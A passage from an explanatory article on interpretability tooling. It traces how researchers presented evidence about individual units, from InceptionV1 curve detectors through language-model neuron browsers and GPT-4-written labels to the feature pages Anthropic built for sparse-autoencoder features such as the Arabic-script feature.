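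Purity means that the neuron detects only one feature. The images that activate a neuron most strongly can't rule out weaker responses to something else, so Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly they activated the neuron. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each range of activation, including negative values from before the ReLU. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and curves more than 45 degrees from the neuron's preferred orientation. The plot shows activation on the horizontal axis, with the share of each label stacked above it. Nearly all the images with strong activations are curves. Imperfect curves become more common as activation weakens, and strongly negative values come from curves with the wrong orientation.

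This plot gives every band the same width, although strong activations are extremely rare. 3b:379 is active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. When the authors plotted how often each activation occurs, the strong ones were too rare to see. In that plot, the neuron was inactive or barely active for most images labelled as curves, which could suggest that it misses many curves. The authors attribute this result at least partly to labelling errors and to the rarity of clear curves in photographs.

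Their third plot weights each activation by its size. The average activation is

$$\mathbb{E}[a]=\sum_k a_k\,p(a_k)$$

where $p(a_k)$ is the probability of activation level $a_k$, and the plot shows how much each level contributes to the sum. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 in 9% of cases and 300 in 0.5%. The strong cases make up about 5% of the times it is active, but they contribute 1.5 of the total of 2.4, or over 60%. The reasoning is that later layers receive the activation multiplied by a weight, so a strong activation affects them more. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of 3b:379's output.

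That is a small majority. Cammarata and his colleagues explain the remaining 45% as labelling errors and misfires on noisy images. They support this with attribution pictures that show faint curves in supposedly unrelated images. Cammarata had found these images hard to judge because hours of looking at curves had given him afterimages. But the attribution pictures are weaker evidence than they look. They are made up of whatever the neurons in 3a respond to, and many of the 3a neurons that excite 3b:379 are themselves curve detectors. If one of them fired by mistake, the result would look much like a faint curve. This problem doesn't undermine the group's cautious conclusion that if the neuron has a second function, it must be rare.

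"Curve Detectors" also claims that the family of curve-detecting neurons covers every orientation. When the researchers rotated images, one detector's response faded as the next one's rose. But the article's circular plot of the responses has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The article suggests that "double curve" detectors, which respond to two different orientations, help fill these gaps.

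Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same five layers. Some of the features are curve detectors at orientations that no single neuron covers. The double curve neuron 3b:359 splits mainly into a curve detector for each of its two orientations and a leftover double curve feature. The leftover feature shrinks as the penalty on activations increases, so it may be a fault of the autoencoder. One unit that the tour had been unable to categorize splits into detectors for brightness gradients, colour contrast and edges. Gorton calls this a very early report and offers examples rather than a systematic count, but the results suggest that the family classification ran into trouble partly because neurons were the wrong things to classify.

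### Connections across several layers

A click in the tour shows only connections between adjacent layers, but sometimes the informative connection spans more layers. InceptionV1 also has bottlenecks, where the network reduces many channels to a few before applying a larger convolution. Those few channels are often polysemantic, so a diagram that ended at them would be hard to read.

*Visualizing Weights* describes the thread's method for showing connections that span more than one step of the network, called expanded weights. If the first step multiplies the input by a matrix $W_1$ and the second multiplies the result by $W_2$, the researchers ignore the ReLU in between and display the product $W_2W_1$. In practice, their code replaces each non-linear step with the closest linear one and computes a gradient. This gives the same result, and the researchers don't need to know how the network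 stores its weights.

Unit 208 in layer 3b detects a black-and-white centre. Its strongest inputs are five of the black-and-white detectors from 3a described above. Colour inhibits those detectors and they excite unit 208, so each path from a colour detector multiplies a negative weight by a positive one, giving a negative result. The expanded weights to the layer before 3a show directly that colour in the centre inhibits the unit overall, which would be hard to work out from the individual grids.

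Ignoring the ReLU can also make a real connection vanish. Boundary detectors respond where fine texture meets a smooth area, whichever side the texture is on. As a simplified version, let $l$ and $r$ be the amount of fine texture on the left and on the right:

$$\text{boundary}=\mathrm{ReLU}(l-r)+\mathrm{ReLU}(r-l)$$

Expanded weights, which combine the weights of successive layers while ignoring the ReLUs between them, can miss a connection. A toy boundary detector computes $\text{ReLU}(l-r)+\text{ReLU}(r-l)$, where $l$ and $r$ are the amounts of texture on the left and right. With texture only on the left, $l=1$ and $r=0$, and the result is 1. Without the ReLUs, the expression becomes $(l-r)+(r-l)$, which is always zero, so the expanded weights suggest that texture has no effect on the unit, even though the unit depends on it completely. This happens with the real boundary detector 3b:345.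 Voss and colleagues mention computing the gradient for a particular image as one remedy. In the toy case this gives +1 for the left and −1 for the right, which is correct for that image but not for its mirror image. Attribution graphs for language models later took a similar case-by-case approach.

Another difficulty is the number of connections. Researchers can synthesize one picture for each grid position from all the inputs there, instead of drawing a grid for every input. For a car neuron, this produces window-like pictures above wheel-like ones, so one figure can show the second half of OpenAI's car claim. The method works badly where a position responds to several unrelated things, because one picture has to represent all of them. Researchers can also break the weights of a whole group of neurons into a few shared patterns. For six high-low frequency detectors, two patterns explained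 much of the structure, one for fine texture and one for smooth areas. But such a pattern may be polysemantic, and because each group gets its own patterns, the results are harder to combine into a picture of the whole network.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their reading of the weights more strictly. They built a small network of curve detectors from scratch, setting its weights by hand to follow the algorithm they believed they had found. If they had misread the grids, the copy should have responded differently from the original, but its responses to drawn curves were approximately the same across a range of radii and orientations. Nanda puts the original circuit at around 50,000 parameters. The researchers had expected to understand the curve family in a week, but it took them months.

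## What did browsers for language-model neurons show?

A page for a language-model neuron shows passages of text where Microscope showed photographs. The model computes the neuron's activation at every token, so the page colours each token by its activation. A reader finds the most strongly coloured token and guesses which of the words before it affected the activation. Later words can't have affected it, because these models process text from left to right.

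Pages for language-model neurons had no synthesized image at the top. Synthesis changes an input in tiny steps, but tokens are discrete, so a token such as "cat" can't be changed slightly. Attempts to get around this have mostly failed. Text pages therefore had to rely on dataset examples, without the image that helped readers of vision pages tell a curve detector from a clock detector.

The neurons on these pages come from a transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and most later language models. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers at each token, the residual stream, and its layers take turns reading the list and adding to it. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which contain the neurons, work on one token at a time. If $\mathbf{r}$ is the list, a neuron changes it as follows:

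$$\mathbf{r}\ \leftarrow\ \mathbf{r}+\mathrm{Act}(\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}\cdot\mathbf{r})\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$$

The input weights $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}$ determine what the neuron responds to, and the output weights $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$ determine what it adds. The colour of a token shows only the neuron's activation, $\mathrm{Act}(\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}\cdot\mathbf{r})$. Two neurons could activate on much the same tokens and still affect the model's output quite differently.

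### Twenty passages per neuron

Neel Nanda launched Neuroscope in 2022, with one page per neuron. According to *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023), it covered 25 models, including four versions of GPT-2, and each page showed the 20 passages that activated the neuron most. To find these passages, Nanda ran each model on the kind of text it was trained on. Models trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, got 9 billion tokens, and those trained on the Pile, a broader mixture, got 2 billion. The rest got 1.4 billion tokens of web text and 0.3 billion of Python code.

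Garde and colleagues give a passage length of 1,024 tokens, while Gerstner and Schütze (2026) give 2,048 in *GLUScope*. At 1,024 tokens each, 9 billion tokens make about 8.8 million passages, so a page showed one in every 440,000 passages.

Some of the patterns were very narrow. Neuron 456 in one of the smallest models activates on "the" after "love", in what seem to be comments on arts-and-crafts blogs. Browsing is useful for finding patterns like this, which few people would think to search for.

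Neuroscope's pages had no sample of weaker activations, no estimate of the neuron's effect on the output, and no description in words. Nanda treated the 20 passages as a source of guesses about what the neuron detects. A guess can be too broad ("cutlery" for a neuron that detects only forks) or too narrow ("romance novels" for one that detects fiction, if most of the fiction in the corpus is romance).

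He therefore recommended loading the neuron into a separate interactive tool and editing the text to try to disprove the guess. The Deep Visualization Toolbox had allowed the same kind of live testing for images. Editing only whole words can mislead the reader. Suppose a neuron activates on the last token of "E|iff|el| Tower", stops when "Eiffel" is deleted, and is unaffected when everything before "Eiffel" is deleted. It looks like an Eiffel Tower neuron, but it might need only the tokens "E", "iff" and "Tower".

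### A label with a score

In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a description of each neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, for *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Their neuron viewer covered all 307,200 neurons, which are arranged in 48 layers of 6,400. One description reads "references to movies, characters, and entertainment".

The procedure has three steps. First, the researchers ran GPT-2 over 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each and gave GPT-4 the five that activated the neuron most, with the activation at every token. GPT-4 then wrote a short explanation. In the second step, GPT-4 received only this explanation and some other text, and had to predict the neuron's activation at each token. This is the simulation. The third step compares the simulated activations $s_t$ with the real ones $a_t$, using the correlation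 between them:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are the averages. The score is 1 if the simulation rises and falls exactly in step with the neuron, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

A hypothetical neuron might activate on "cat" only after a colour word. Given "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", GPT-4 might well label the neuron "the word 'cat'". A more careful reader would label it "'cat' after a colour". Because that label mentions colours, the simulator might predict some activation on the colour words too.

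| | the | black | cat | saw | the | white | cat | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | |
| Simulated from "the word 'cat'" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Simulated from "'cat' after a colour" | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0.87 |

The wrong label scores higher, but the order reverses on "a cat saw the black cat". There the first label scores 0.63, because the simulator also predicts an activation on the first "cat", and the second label scores 0.88. But the neuron's top passages contain hardly any uses of "cat" without "black", and random passages seldom mention cats at all, so the test may never include the case that separates the two labels.

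OpenAI acknowledged that the results were poor. The "vast majority" of the explanations scored badly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that, according to GPT-4, the explanation accounted for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. Most of these neurons weren't very interesting, and GPT-4 failed to explain many interesting ones. The method also did worse on larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

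Some of this was due to GPT-4's limits as an explainer. People wrote better explanations, stronger models wrote better ones than weaker models, and scores improved when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them. But even a good writer can't fully describe a neuron with many meanings in a short label. *NeuronScope* (2026), an unrelated project despite its name, sorts a neuron's activations into several groups by meaning and refines an explanation for each group.

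A high score also doesn't show how the neuron affects later layers. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. Later layers might use it to start the next word with a capital letter or to count sentences, and the same label would fit both.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-2 XL labels in two ways. The first test checked whether a neuron activated on all text about the labelled concept and on no other text. The second intervened on the neuron to see whether it carried the concept's influence through the model. Even the most confident labels had high error rates, and their neurons carried little or none of the concept's influence. The first test is strict, since a label can be useful without being exactly right. Failing the second is more serious, because a researcher who looks up a neuron to change the model's behaviour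 relies on that causal link.

Still, the label gave each neuron a phrase as its name, where the circuits articles had used a synthesized image. Readers could search for these phrases, whereas finding anything in Neuroscope's passages had meant reading them. They could also use the score to judge how far to trust a phrase before they looked at any evidence. But a neat label above the passages affects how people read them, so it could mislead readers. A shared label such as "movies" can also hide differences between neurons, just as "floppy ear" would have in GoogLeNet.

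Simulation was expensive because GPT-4 had to make a prediction for every token. Neuronpedia, a site that used the same method that summer, paid about 24 cents to score one label. At that price, scoring one label per neuron in GPT-2 XL would cost about $74,000. Later scoring methods mostly replaced simulation with a cheaper test, in which a model reads the label and picks out the passages that should activate the unit. OpenAI's method of writing the labels stayed in use longer. In 2026, a Neuronpedia page for a feature in a small model still showed a label that a newer model had written with this method, with the words "No Scores" next to it.

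### Several kinds of evidence on one page

By late 2023, a researcher who wanted both Neuroscope's passages and OpenAI's label for a neuron had to visit two sites. DeepDecipher, which Garde and colleagues built at Apart Research, showed both in one interface and added output from Neuron to Graph, a method that automates the editing Nanda recommended. Neuron to Graph starts from a token that strongly activates the neuron, replaces the earlier tokens and records which replacements change the activation. It then graphs the token sequences that affect the activation. For the Eiffel Tower neuron, such a graph could show that "el" has no effect.

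DeepDecipher gave every model, layer and neuron its own page with a fixed link, and other programs could download the same data. Readers could also search for neurons whose graphs contained a given token. In one six-layer model, seven neurons responded to "hello" and none to "hola". This fits with the model's training data, which its makers had filtered for English. Eight neurons responded to "apple". Judging by their graphs, five were about the company, two were about the fruit and one was ambiguous.

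Some of the other searches provide weaker evidence. Garde and colleagues counted 20 neurons for "love", 9 for "happy", 5 for "sad" and none for "morose", and offered such counts as a rough measure of how finely a model represents emotions. But "love" is far more common than "morose", and a model might need more neurons for common words whatever they mean.

No neuron yet had all three kinds of evidence on its page. Neuroscope's passages were available for all 25 models, but the graphs covered only one model and OpenAI's labels covered two others, GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL. Even when a page has several panels, agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. Garde and colleagues point out that all three methods start from the examples that activate a neuron most. If those examples are unrepresentative, the passages, the graph and the label will all be wrong in the same way. Garde and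 colleagues had not yet tested the site much with users.

### Labels as a game

Johnny Lin started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference site for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. It used OpenAI's data and code, plus data from Neuroscope. William Saunders, who had helped build OpenAI's viewer, advised Lin informally. Lin soon turned the site into a word game because he wanted people without technical knowledge to help. Players saw the passages that most activated a neuron, then either voted for an existing explanation or wrote a new one, which the site scored by simulation. The first round covered layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. The game later included pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop.

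Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that people explained neurons better. But players were competing for high scores, and the scoring had the weakness shown in the cat example. In notes on Neuronpedia, one player complained of "GPT's incorrect answer, which scores more points", and another thought that the leading explanation for a neuron had won by overgeneralizing.

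Some players objected to the puzzles themselves. Many neurons responded to two or more unrelated patterns, and Nanda suggested a button for marking a neuron as a "polysemantic mess". Others said that a page of activations could never establish a neuron's function, because it didn't show what the neuron read from the residual stream or wrote back to it. Several recommended replacing neurons with directions. Cunningham and two colleagues supplied features from their sparse autoencoders, and these appeared in the game before Lin closed it in early 2024. He rebuilt the site around sparse autoencoders, having concluded that crowdsourced labels were useful for only one narrow research question.

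### Neurons with a gate

All of these browsers assumed that a large positive activation is the one worth looking at. That was reasonable for GPT-2, but many newer models, including Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, use gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the residual stream. One reading, $x_{\text{gate}}$, goes through a smooth relative of the ReLU called Swish, and the other, $x_{\text{in}}$, doesn't:

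$$\text{activation}=\mathrm{Swish}(x_{\text{gate}})\cdot x_{\text{in}},\qquad \mathrm{Swish}(x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Each reading can be positive or negative, and the activation is positive when both have the same sign. If the gate reading is 2 and the other is 3, the activation is about 5.3. If they are −1 and −3, it is only about 0.8, because Swish shrinks negative numbers almost to zero. A list of the 20 strongest positive activations would therefore be full of cases where both readings are positive, and might never include one where both are negative.

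GLUScope, which Gerstner and Schütze released in February 2026, therefore shows separate examples for each combination, and says how often each one occurs. It covers OLMo-7B, an open model whose training data is also public. Their main example is neuron 31.9634, in the last layer. Its output weights point towards the token "again", while both sets of input weights point away from it. Since the two sets are so similar, Gerstner and Schütze expected the two readings to have the same sign most of the time, which would make most activations positive. The page contradicted them:

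| Gate reading | Other reading | Activation | Share of tokens | Pattern in the strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | Negative | 67.7% | The next token is usually an adverb, such as "meanwhile" or "later" |
| Negative | Negative | Positive | 17.34% | "Again" is often the next token, or a plausible one |
| Positive | Positive | Positive | Part of the remaining 15% | None obvious |
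| Negative | Positive | Negative | Part of the remaining 15% | None obvious |

The clearest pattern is in the second row. These activations often fall on "once", as in "once again", and they raise the score of "again" where the model already ranks it highly. But they never exceed 1.58, while activations with a positive gate range from −5.12 to 3.48. A reader of a page built like Neuroscope's would probably have given up on the neuron, because the page would have shown the top of that range, where the two strongest examples are on "door" and the end of "volcanoes".

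The tool's own developers chose this one neuron, so the example shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. They also already knew from the weights to look for "again". GLUScope's pages don't show weights yet, though Gerstner and Schütze plan to add them.

GLUScope has pages for only a few selected neurons, on the grounds that nobody can look at every neuron in a model. Each page shows 256 examples, 16 for each of four quantities under each of four sign combinations. The underlying data covers every neuron. Collecting it took about five days on one GPU. The sample was just over 20 million tokens, far less text than Nanda used. Anyone can generate another page from this data in 30 to 60 seconds and submit it to the site.

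That saves a lot of work, since OLMo-7B has about 350,000 neurons and a full set of pages would take one machine at least four months. But unlike a visitor to Microscope, a reader can't browse neighbouring neurons or check whether 31.9634 is typical of its layer without running code. In November 2026 Neuronpedia announced the opposite choice in *The Residual Stream*. After more than two years devoted mainly to other units, it was returning to neurons, with 8.6 million from nine models.

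## What did the 2023 dictionary-learning browsers put on a feature's page?

Unlike a neuron, which is part of the model, a feature exists only after a sparse autoencoder has been trained, so the researchers who first displayed features also had to show that the model used them. They put more kinds of evidence on a page than Neuroscope had. Independent researchers tried out most of these displays in the summer of 2023, and Anthropic built a browser around similar ones that October.

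### Features in forum posts

In July 2023 Logan Riggs Smith, one of Cunningham's co-authors, published *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, about features from one MLP layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model. It included static screenshots, mostly of feature 52, and a link to a spreadsheet from a quick check of 70 features, at about two minutes each. Smith favoured features that two separately trained autoencoders had both learned, since they are unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

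The strongest examples for feature 52 were dollar signs that open a formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language. In one passage the activation was 3.5 on the first opening dollar sign and 5 on the second. To see which earlier tokens mattered, Smith deleted them one at a time, ran the model again and coloured each token by how far its removal changed the activation on the last token. Deleting the end of the first formula lowered the final activation from 5 to 3.5. Nanda had advised readers of Neuroscope to do this kind of editing themselves, while Smith's display included the results. Smith pointed out that if either of two words is enough to activate a feature, deleting them one at a time changes nothing, so the method misses both.

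Smith also worried that the strongest examples were misleading, so he divided the activations into bins, such as 1 to 2 and 2 to 3, and took an example from each. Almost all of them were LaTeX, but one with an activation of only 0.14 was the dollar sign in "$ 100 billion tariff". That example, which he would have missed if he had looked only at the strongest ones, led him to test words about money. Adding "sold" sharply reduced the activation. He then put every token in the vocabulary, one by one, in front of " for all $", and the tokens that lowered the activation most tended to be about money.

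Smith's other display, the logit lens, converts a feature's direction into the tokens it promotes. In his first post, neither the dollar feature nor the ten features that matched most closely between the two autoencoders gave meaningful tokens. The display worked much better in his second post, *Really Strong Features Found in Residual Stream* (2023), where he trained the autoencoder on the residual stream. A direction there has as many entries as the model's representation of a token, so he could multiply it directly by the matrix that produces the logits. A feature for the first token of a surname promoted "Jr" and "Sr", along with endings such as "hoff" and "worth".

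Cunningham and colleagues submitted their paper on 15 September 2023 and released their code, but no browser. Their figure for the apostrophe feature combines two of these displays. One chart counts the tokens that activate the feature in each range of activation, and shows that the strong activations are on apostrophes while the weaker ones include other punctuation. This kind of chart is readable only if the feature activates on a few different tokens. The other chart lists the tokens whose logits fall when the researchers ablate the feature. About 12,000 logits fall, and the chart leaves out changes smaller than 0.1.

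Cunningham and colleagues also printed GPT-4's labels for the first five features in one dictionary, whose order is arbitrary, with scores from OpenAI's method. The highest score, 0.57, went to a label that described a feature as responding to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names. The label "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means that predictions based on it had a slight negative correlation with the feature's actual activations. Readers of a feature browser see similar pages when they look beyond the examples that researchers picked.

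### Why a feature needs a three-part address

Anthropic published its browser with *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October 2023. The browser covers 90 dictionaries, each with 512 to 131,072 features. Bricken and colleagues trained the dictionaries on two one-layer transformers that differ only in their random starting weights.

Anthropic's feature addresses have three parts. In A/1/3450, "A" is the transformer, "1" is the dictionary-learning run and "3450" is the feature. The address includes the run because another run on the same model would learn a somewhat different set of features in a different order. Microscope didn't need a run number for a unit such as 4c:447, because everyone who downloads the same network gets the same unit 447. Anthropic also gives neurons addresses, such as A/neurons/489, so a reader can compare a neuron's page with a feature's.

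The middle number matters because a dictionary's size affects what its features mean. Runs A/0 to A/5 use the same sparsity penalty but increase in size. A/0 has 512 features, and A/0/45 seems to activate on every token of base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In A/1, which has 4,096 features, this feature splits into three, so a claim about "the base64 feature" is ambiguous unless it specifies the run.

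Each page has a histogram of the feature's activations, passages from different parts of the activation range, and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. Underlines in the passages mark the effects of ablation. Features from some runs, including A/0 and A/1, also have an automatic label. Readers can search and sort the features, or find them on a map.

### Activation density and activation intervals

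A feature's activation density is the share of tokens on which it is active. It is a useful first check because very rare features are usually not worth reading about. In A/1, 168 of the 4,096 features never activated on the 100 million tokens used for the displays, and another 292 activated on fewer than one in a million. Anthropic's researchers found that almost none of these ultra-rare features were interpretable and suspected that they were by-products of training. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda (2023) replicated the work on another one-layer model and put about 60% of the features in the ultra-rare group.

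The histogram shows how many tokens activate the feature weakly and how many strongly, but not whether weak activations mean the same thing as strong ones. To help readers check this, the page also samples examples from evenly spaced activation intervals between zero and the feature's maximum. The strongest examples come first, and further down are groups with labels such as "subsample interval 5", where the activation is about half as high as in interval 0.

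Even spacing matters because weak activations are usually far more common than strong ones. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens and 900 of them fall in the lowest tenth of its range. A random sample of 20 active tokens would contain about 18 weak ones, while a top-20 list would contain none. Taking two from each tenth covers the whole range but makes strong activations look much more common than they are, so readers need the histogram to correct for this.

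The Anthropic researchers explain that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning in their strongest examples, and that weaker examples reveal their other meanings. They had come to see their earlier work's focus on strong examples as a weakness. When they checked features across the whole range of activations, their interpretations fit the higher intervals better than the lower ones. They suggest that a learned direction might be at a slight angle to the one the model uses, which would cause errors mainly where the activation is weak.

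Each example shows the selected token with four more on either side, compared with 64 tokens in OpenAI's excerpts and at least 1,024 in Neuroscope's passages. Many of these short examples fit on one screen, so a reader can compare them quickly. This works well for a feature for DNA sequences but less well for one for text about fantasy games, because the words that establish the topic may be a paragraph away. The researchers also took only ten tokens from each source text, so the 100 million tokens came from about ten million texts. This makes it harder for one long document to fill a page.

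### Logit weights

Logit weights estimate how much an active feature raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. OpenAI's neuron labels had left this out. For a feature with direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, the logit weights are

$$\mathbf{v}_i=\mathbf{d}_i\,W_{\text{down}}\,\pi\,L\,W_{\text{unembed}}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ maps the direction from the MLP neurons to the residual stream. The model then normalizes the residual stream, and how it does so depends on everything else in the stream, so the researchers replace that step with $\pi$, which removes the mean, and $L$, a fixed rescaling. $W_{\text{unembed}}$ converts the result into one number per token. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the model's probabilities, so only the differences between these numbers matter, and the researchers shift them to make the median zero.

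In a one-layer model, only the normalization comes between the MLP and the output, so this calculation is approximately correct. In a deeper model, later layers also process the feature's output and can amplify or cancel it. Smith's first attempt was in the third of six layers, which may be part of why it failed.

A feature's logit weights sometimes explain puzzling examples. A/0/341 activates most strongly on "the" in mathematical text, but also on words such as "special" and "this". Its logit weights promote words such as "denominator" and "latter", which suggests that it predicts the rest of a noun phrase. That would explain the activations on "special" and "this", which also come before nouns.

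They also help explain the three base64 features. A/1/2357 activates mainly on letters in base64 strings and A/1/2364 on digits. The two promote nearly the same tokens, except that the digit feature gives other digits much lower weights. This is likely because the model's tokenizer merges neighbouring digits, such as 8 and 9, into a single token, "89", so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. The model can use this to predict the next token even in a random string.

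The examples for the third feature, A/1/1544, had no obvious pattern. One token it responded to was "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. The researchers then decoded the top examples for all three features. Those for A/1/1544 contained ordinary text, and the others did not. All the evidence was on the pages, but a reader would have needed to recognise the strings as encoded text and run them through a decoder.

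Most of the numbers in a list of logit weights mean very little. For example, two features, one from each transformer, activate on "pone", the abbreviation for the journal *PLoS One* in citations. Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated. Both features strongly promote the full stop that follows "pone", and the rest of their weights appear to be interference from other features. A reader should therefore look for a group of tokens whose weights are clearly separated from the rest, and ignore the order of the other tokens.

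### Ablation as coloured underlines

A large logit weight doesn't guarantee a large effect. The feature might activate too weakly to matter, or only where other parts of the model already make the promoted tokens very unlikely. The approximation of the normalization step might also be poor. Ablation avoids these problems because it measures the effect on the model's actual output.

The researchers run the model on a passage up to the MLP layer and compute the feature's activation $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ at every token. They subtract only this feature's contribution,

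$$\mathbf{x}\ \leftarrow\ \mathbf{x}-f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

and let the model finish. The rest of the layer's activity stays in place, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. For each token $t$ in the passage, they record

$$\Delta_t=\log p(t)-\log p_{\text{ablated}}(t)$$

where both probabilities are the model's predictions for that token from the text before it. If $\Delta_t$ is positive, the feature was helping and the token gets a blue underline. If it is negative, the feature was hurting the prediction and the underline is red.

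An orange background marks where the feature is active. The background and the underline are often on different tokens, since a feature that activates on one token affects the prediction of the next. In the sequence A B C, a useful feature that activates on B gives B an orange background and C a blue underline.

A toy calculation shows why the page has both logit weights and underlines. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the logit of the token that comes next. If the model gave that token a probability of 50%, ablating the feature lowers it to about 12%, and $\Delta_t$ is 1.43. If the probability was 99.9%, ablation lowers it only to 99.3%, and $\Delta_t$ is about 0.006. The logit weight is the same in both cases, but the feature has much less effect on the probability in the second.

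The underlines can also show that an activation is useful when the highlighted token alone makes it look like a false positive. The DNA feature A/1/2937 is active on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", before the sequence itself begins. The model had detected a prefix that usually introduces DNA, and ablating the feature makes the model worse at predicting the letters that follow.

### An automatic label with a harder test

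Claude 2 wrote Anthropic's labels using a version of OpenAI's method. GPT-4 had been given only the excerpts that activated a neuron most strongly, but Claude received 49 short examples: ten from the top activation interval, two from each of 12 other intervals, five random ones, and ten showing the tokens that activate the feature most in other contexts. It also received lists of the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses most. The label for feature 3647, for example, is "Abstract adjectives/verbs in credit/debt legal text".

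To score a label, Claude used it to predict the feature's activations in 60 new examples. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and real activations. Twenty of the 60 examples contain the tokens that activate the feature most strongly, but out of context. For a feature that activates on "the" in machine-learning text, these examples contain "the" in other kinds of writing. Such examples would lower the score of an overly broad label, such as "the word 'cat'" in the earlier example.

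The score covers only what activates the feature. In a separate test, Claude used labels to pick out the tokens a feature promotes and was right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So even when a label has a high score, a reader still has to check the label against the logit weights.

### The Arabic-script feature

The feature A/1/3450 activates on text in Arabic script, which Farsi and Urdu also use. Bricken and colleagues chose it partly because a program can recognise the script, so they could check the feature on far more text than anyone could read. They admit that they cherry-picked their detailed examples for this reason.

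Their test, which they call a proxy, compares how likely a string $s$ is in Arabic script with how likely it is in the training text as a whole. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log\frac{P(s\mid\text{Arabic})}{P(s)}=\log\frac{P(\text{Arabic}\mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

*Towards Monosemanticity* sets $P(\text{Arabic}\mid s)$ to 1 if every character in the string $s$ belongs to an Arabic Unicode block, and to $10^{-10}$ otherwise. About 0.13% of training tokens are in Arabic script, so $P(\text{Arabic})$ is 0.0013. A string's score is the natural log of $P(\text{Arabic}\mid s)/P(\text{Arabic})$, which is about 6.6 for entirely Arabic strings and about −16.4 for all others. Punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts counts as non-Arabic, so the test can mark an activation as wrong when it falls on a comma in an Arabic sentence.

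By this test, Arabic script makes up 81% of the tokens on which A/1/3450 is active, over 600 times its share of the text overall. The figure rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. If a page showed only the strongest examples, the feature would look like an almost perfect Arabic detector. Random activations would include many more non-Arabic tokens, but would not show that these are concentrated where the activation is weak.

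When the researchers weighted each activation by its size, as in *Curve Detectors*, most of the total came from Arabic text. This supports calling the feature an Arabic-script feature. It doesn't explain what purpose, if any, the weak activations on other text serve.

The feature's logit weights form two groups. The larger is centred on zero, and a small one far to the right consists of Arabic characters and tokens that help to spell them, including the two that often form the first half of an Arabic character. The underlines show the same effect in real text. In one short passage the feature was active on every token, and ablating it made the model worse at predicting all the Arabic tokens but better at predicting the full stop, as expected of a feature that promotes Arabic characters at the expense of everything else. The effect was smaller but still present at about half the feature's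 maximum strength.

The researchers also ran an experiment that readers can't run on a fixed page. They gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue with more numbers, and held A/1/3450 at its highest observed value while the model continued the text. The continuation matched their interpretation of the feature.

| Claim about A/1/3450 | Measurement in the paper | Where a reader can check it |
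|---|---|---|
| It activates mainly on Arabic script | 0.13% of all tokens, 81% of those on which it is active | Dataset examples |
| It is more specific when strongly active | 25% Arabic when barely active, 98% above 5 | Examples by activation interval |
| It promotes Arabic tokens | A separate group of high logit weights | Logit weights |
| The model uses it to predict Arabic | Predictions get worse after ablation | Underlines |
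| Its activity follows the presence of Arabic script | Correlation of 0.74 with the test | Only in part: its own page leaves out the misses |
| Another model has a similar feature | Correlation of 0.91 with B/1/1334 | The page for B/1/1334 |

The percentages come from plots in the paper, where the researchers coloured each bar of the histogram by the result of the Arabic test. Most features have no such test, so readers can judge them only by the examples.

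The last row of the table concerns the second transformer. The researchers searched run B/1 for the feature whose activations best matched those of A/1/3450 across about 41 million tokens. They found B/1/1334, which is even more specific to Arabic at low activations. The two features' logit weights have a correlation of only 0.23 because of noise around zero, but both sets of weights have the same separate group of Arabic tokens. For a typical feature in A/1, the best match in B/1 has a correlation of 0.72. These matches make it unlikely that the Arabic feature is an accident of one training run, though both models learned from the same data and have the same design.

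The nearest neuron, A/neurons/489, also has a page. It responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic accounts for only a small part of its activity. The feature's direction is spread over many neurons, 27 of which have coefficients with a magnitude of at least 0.1. The three coefficients largest in magnitude are negative.

### All the features active on one text

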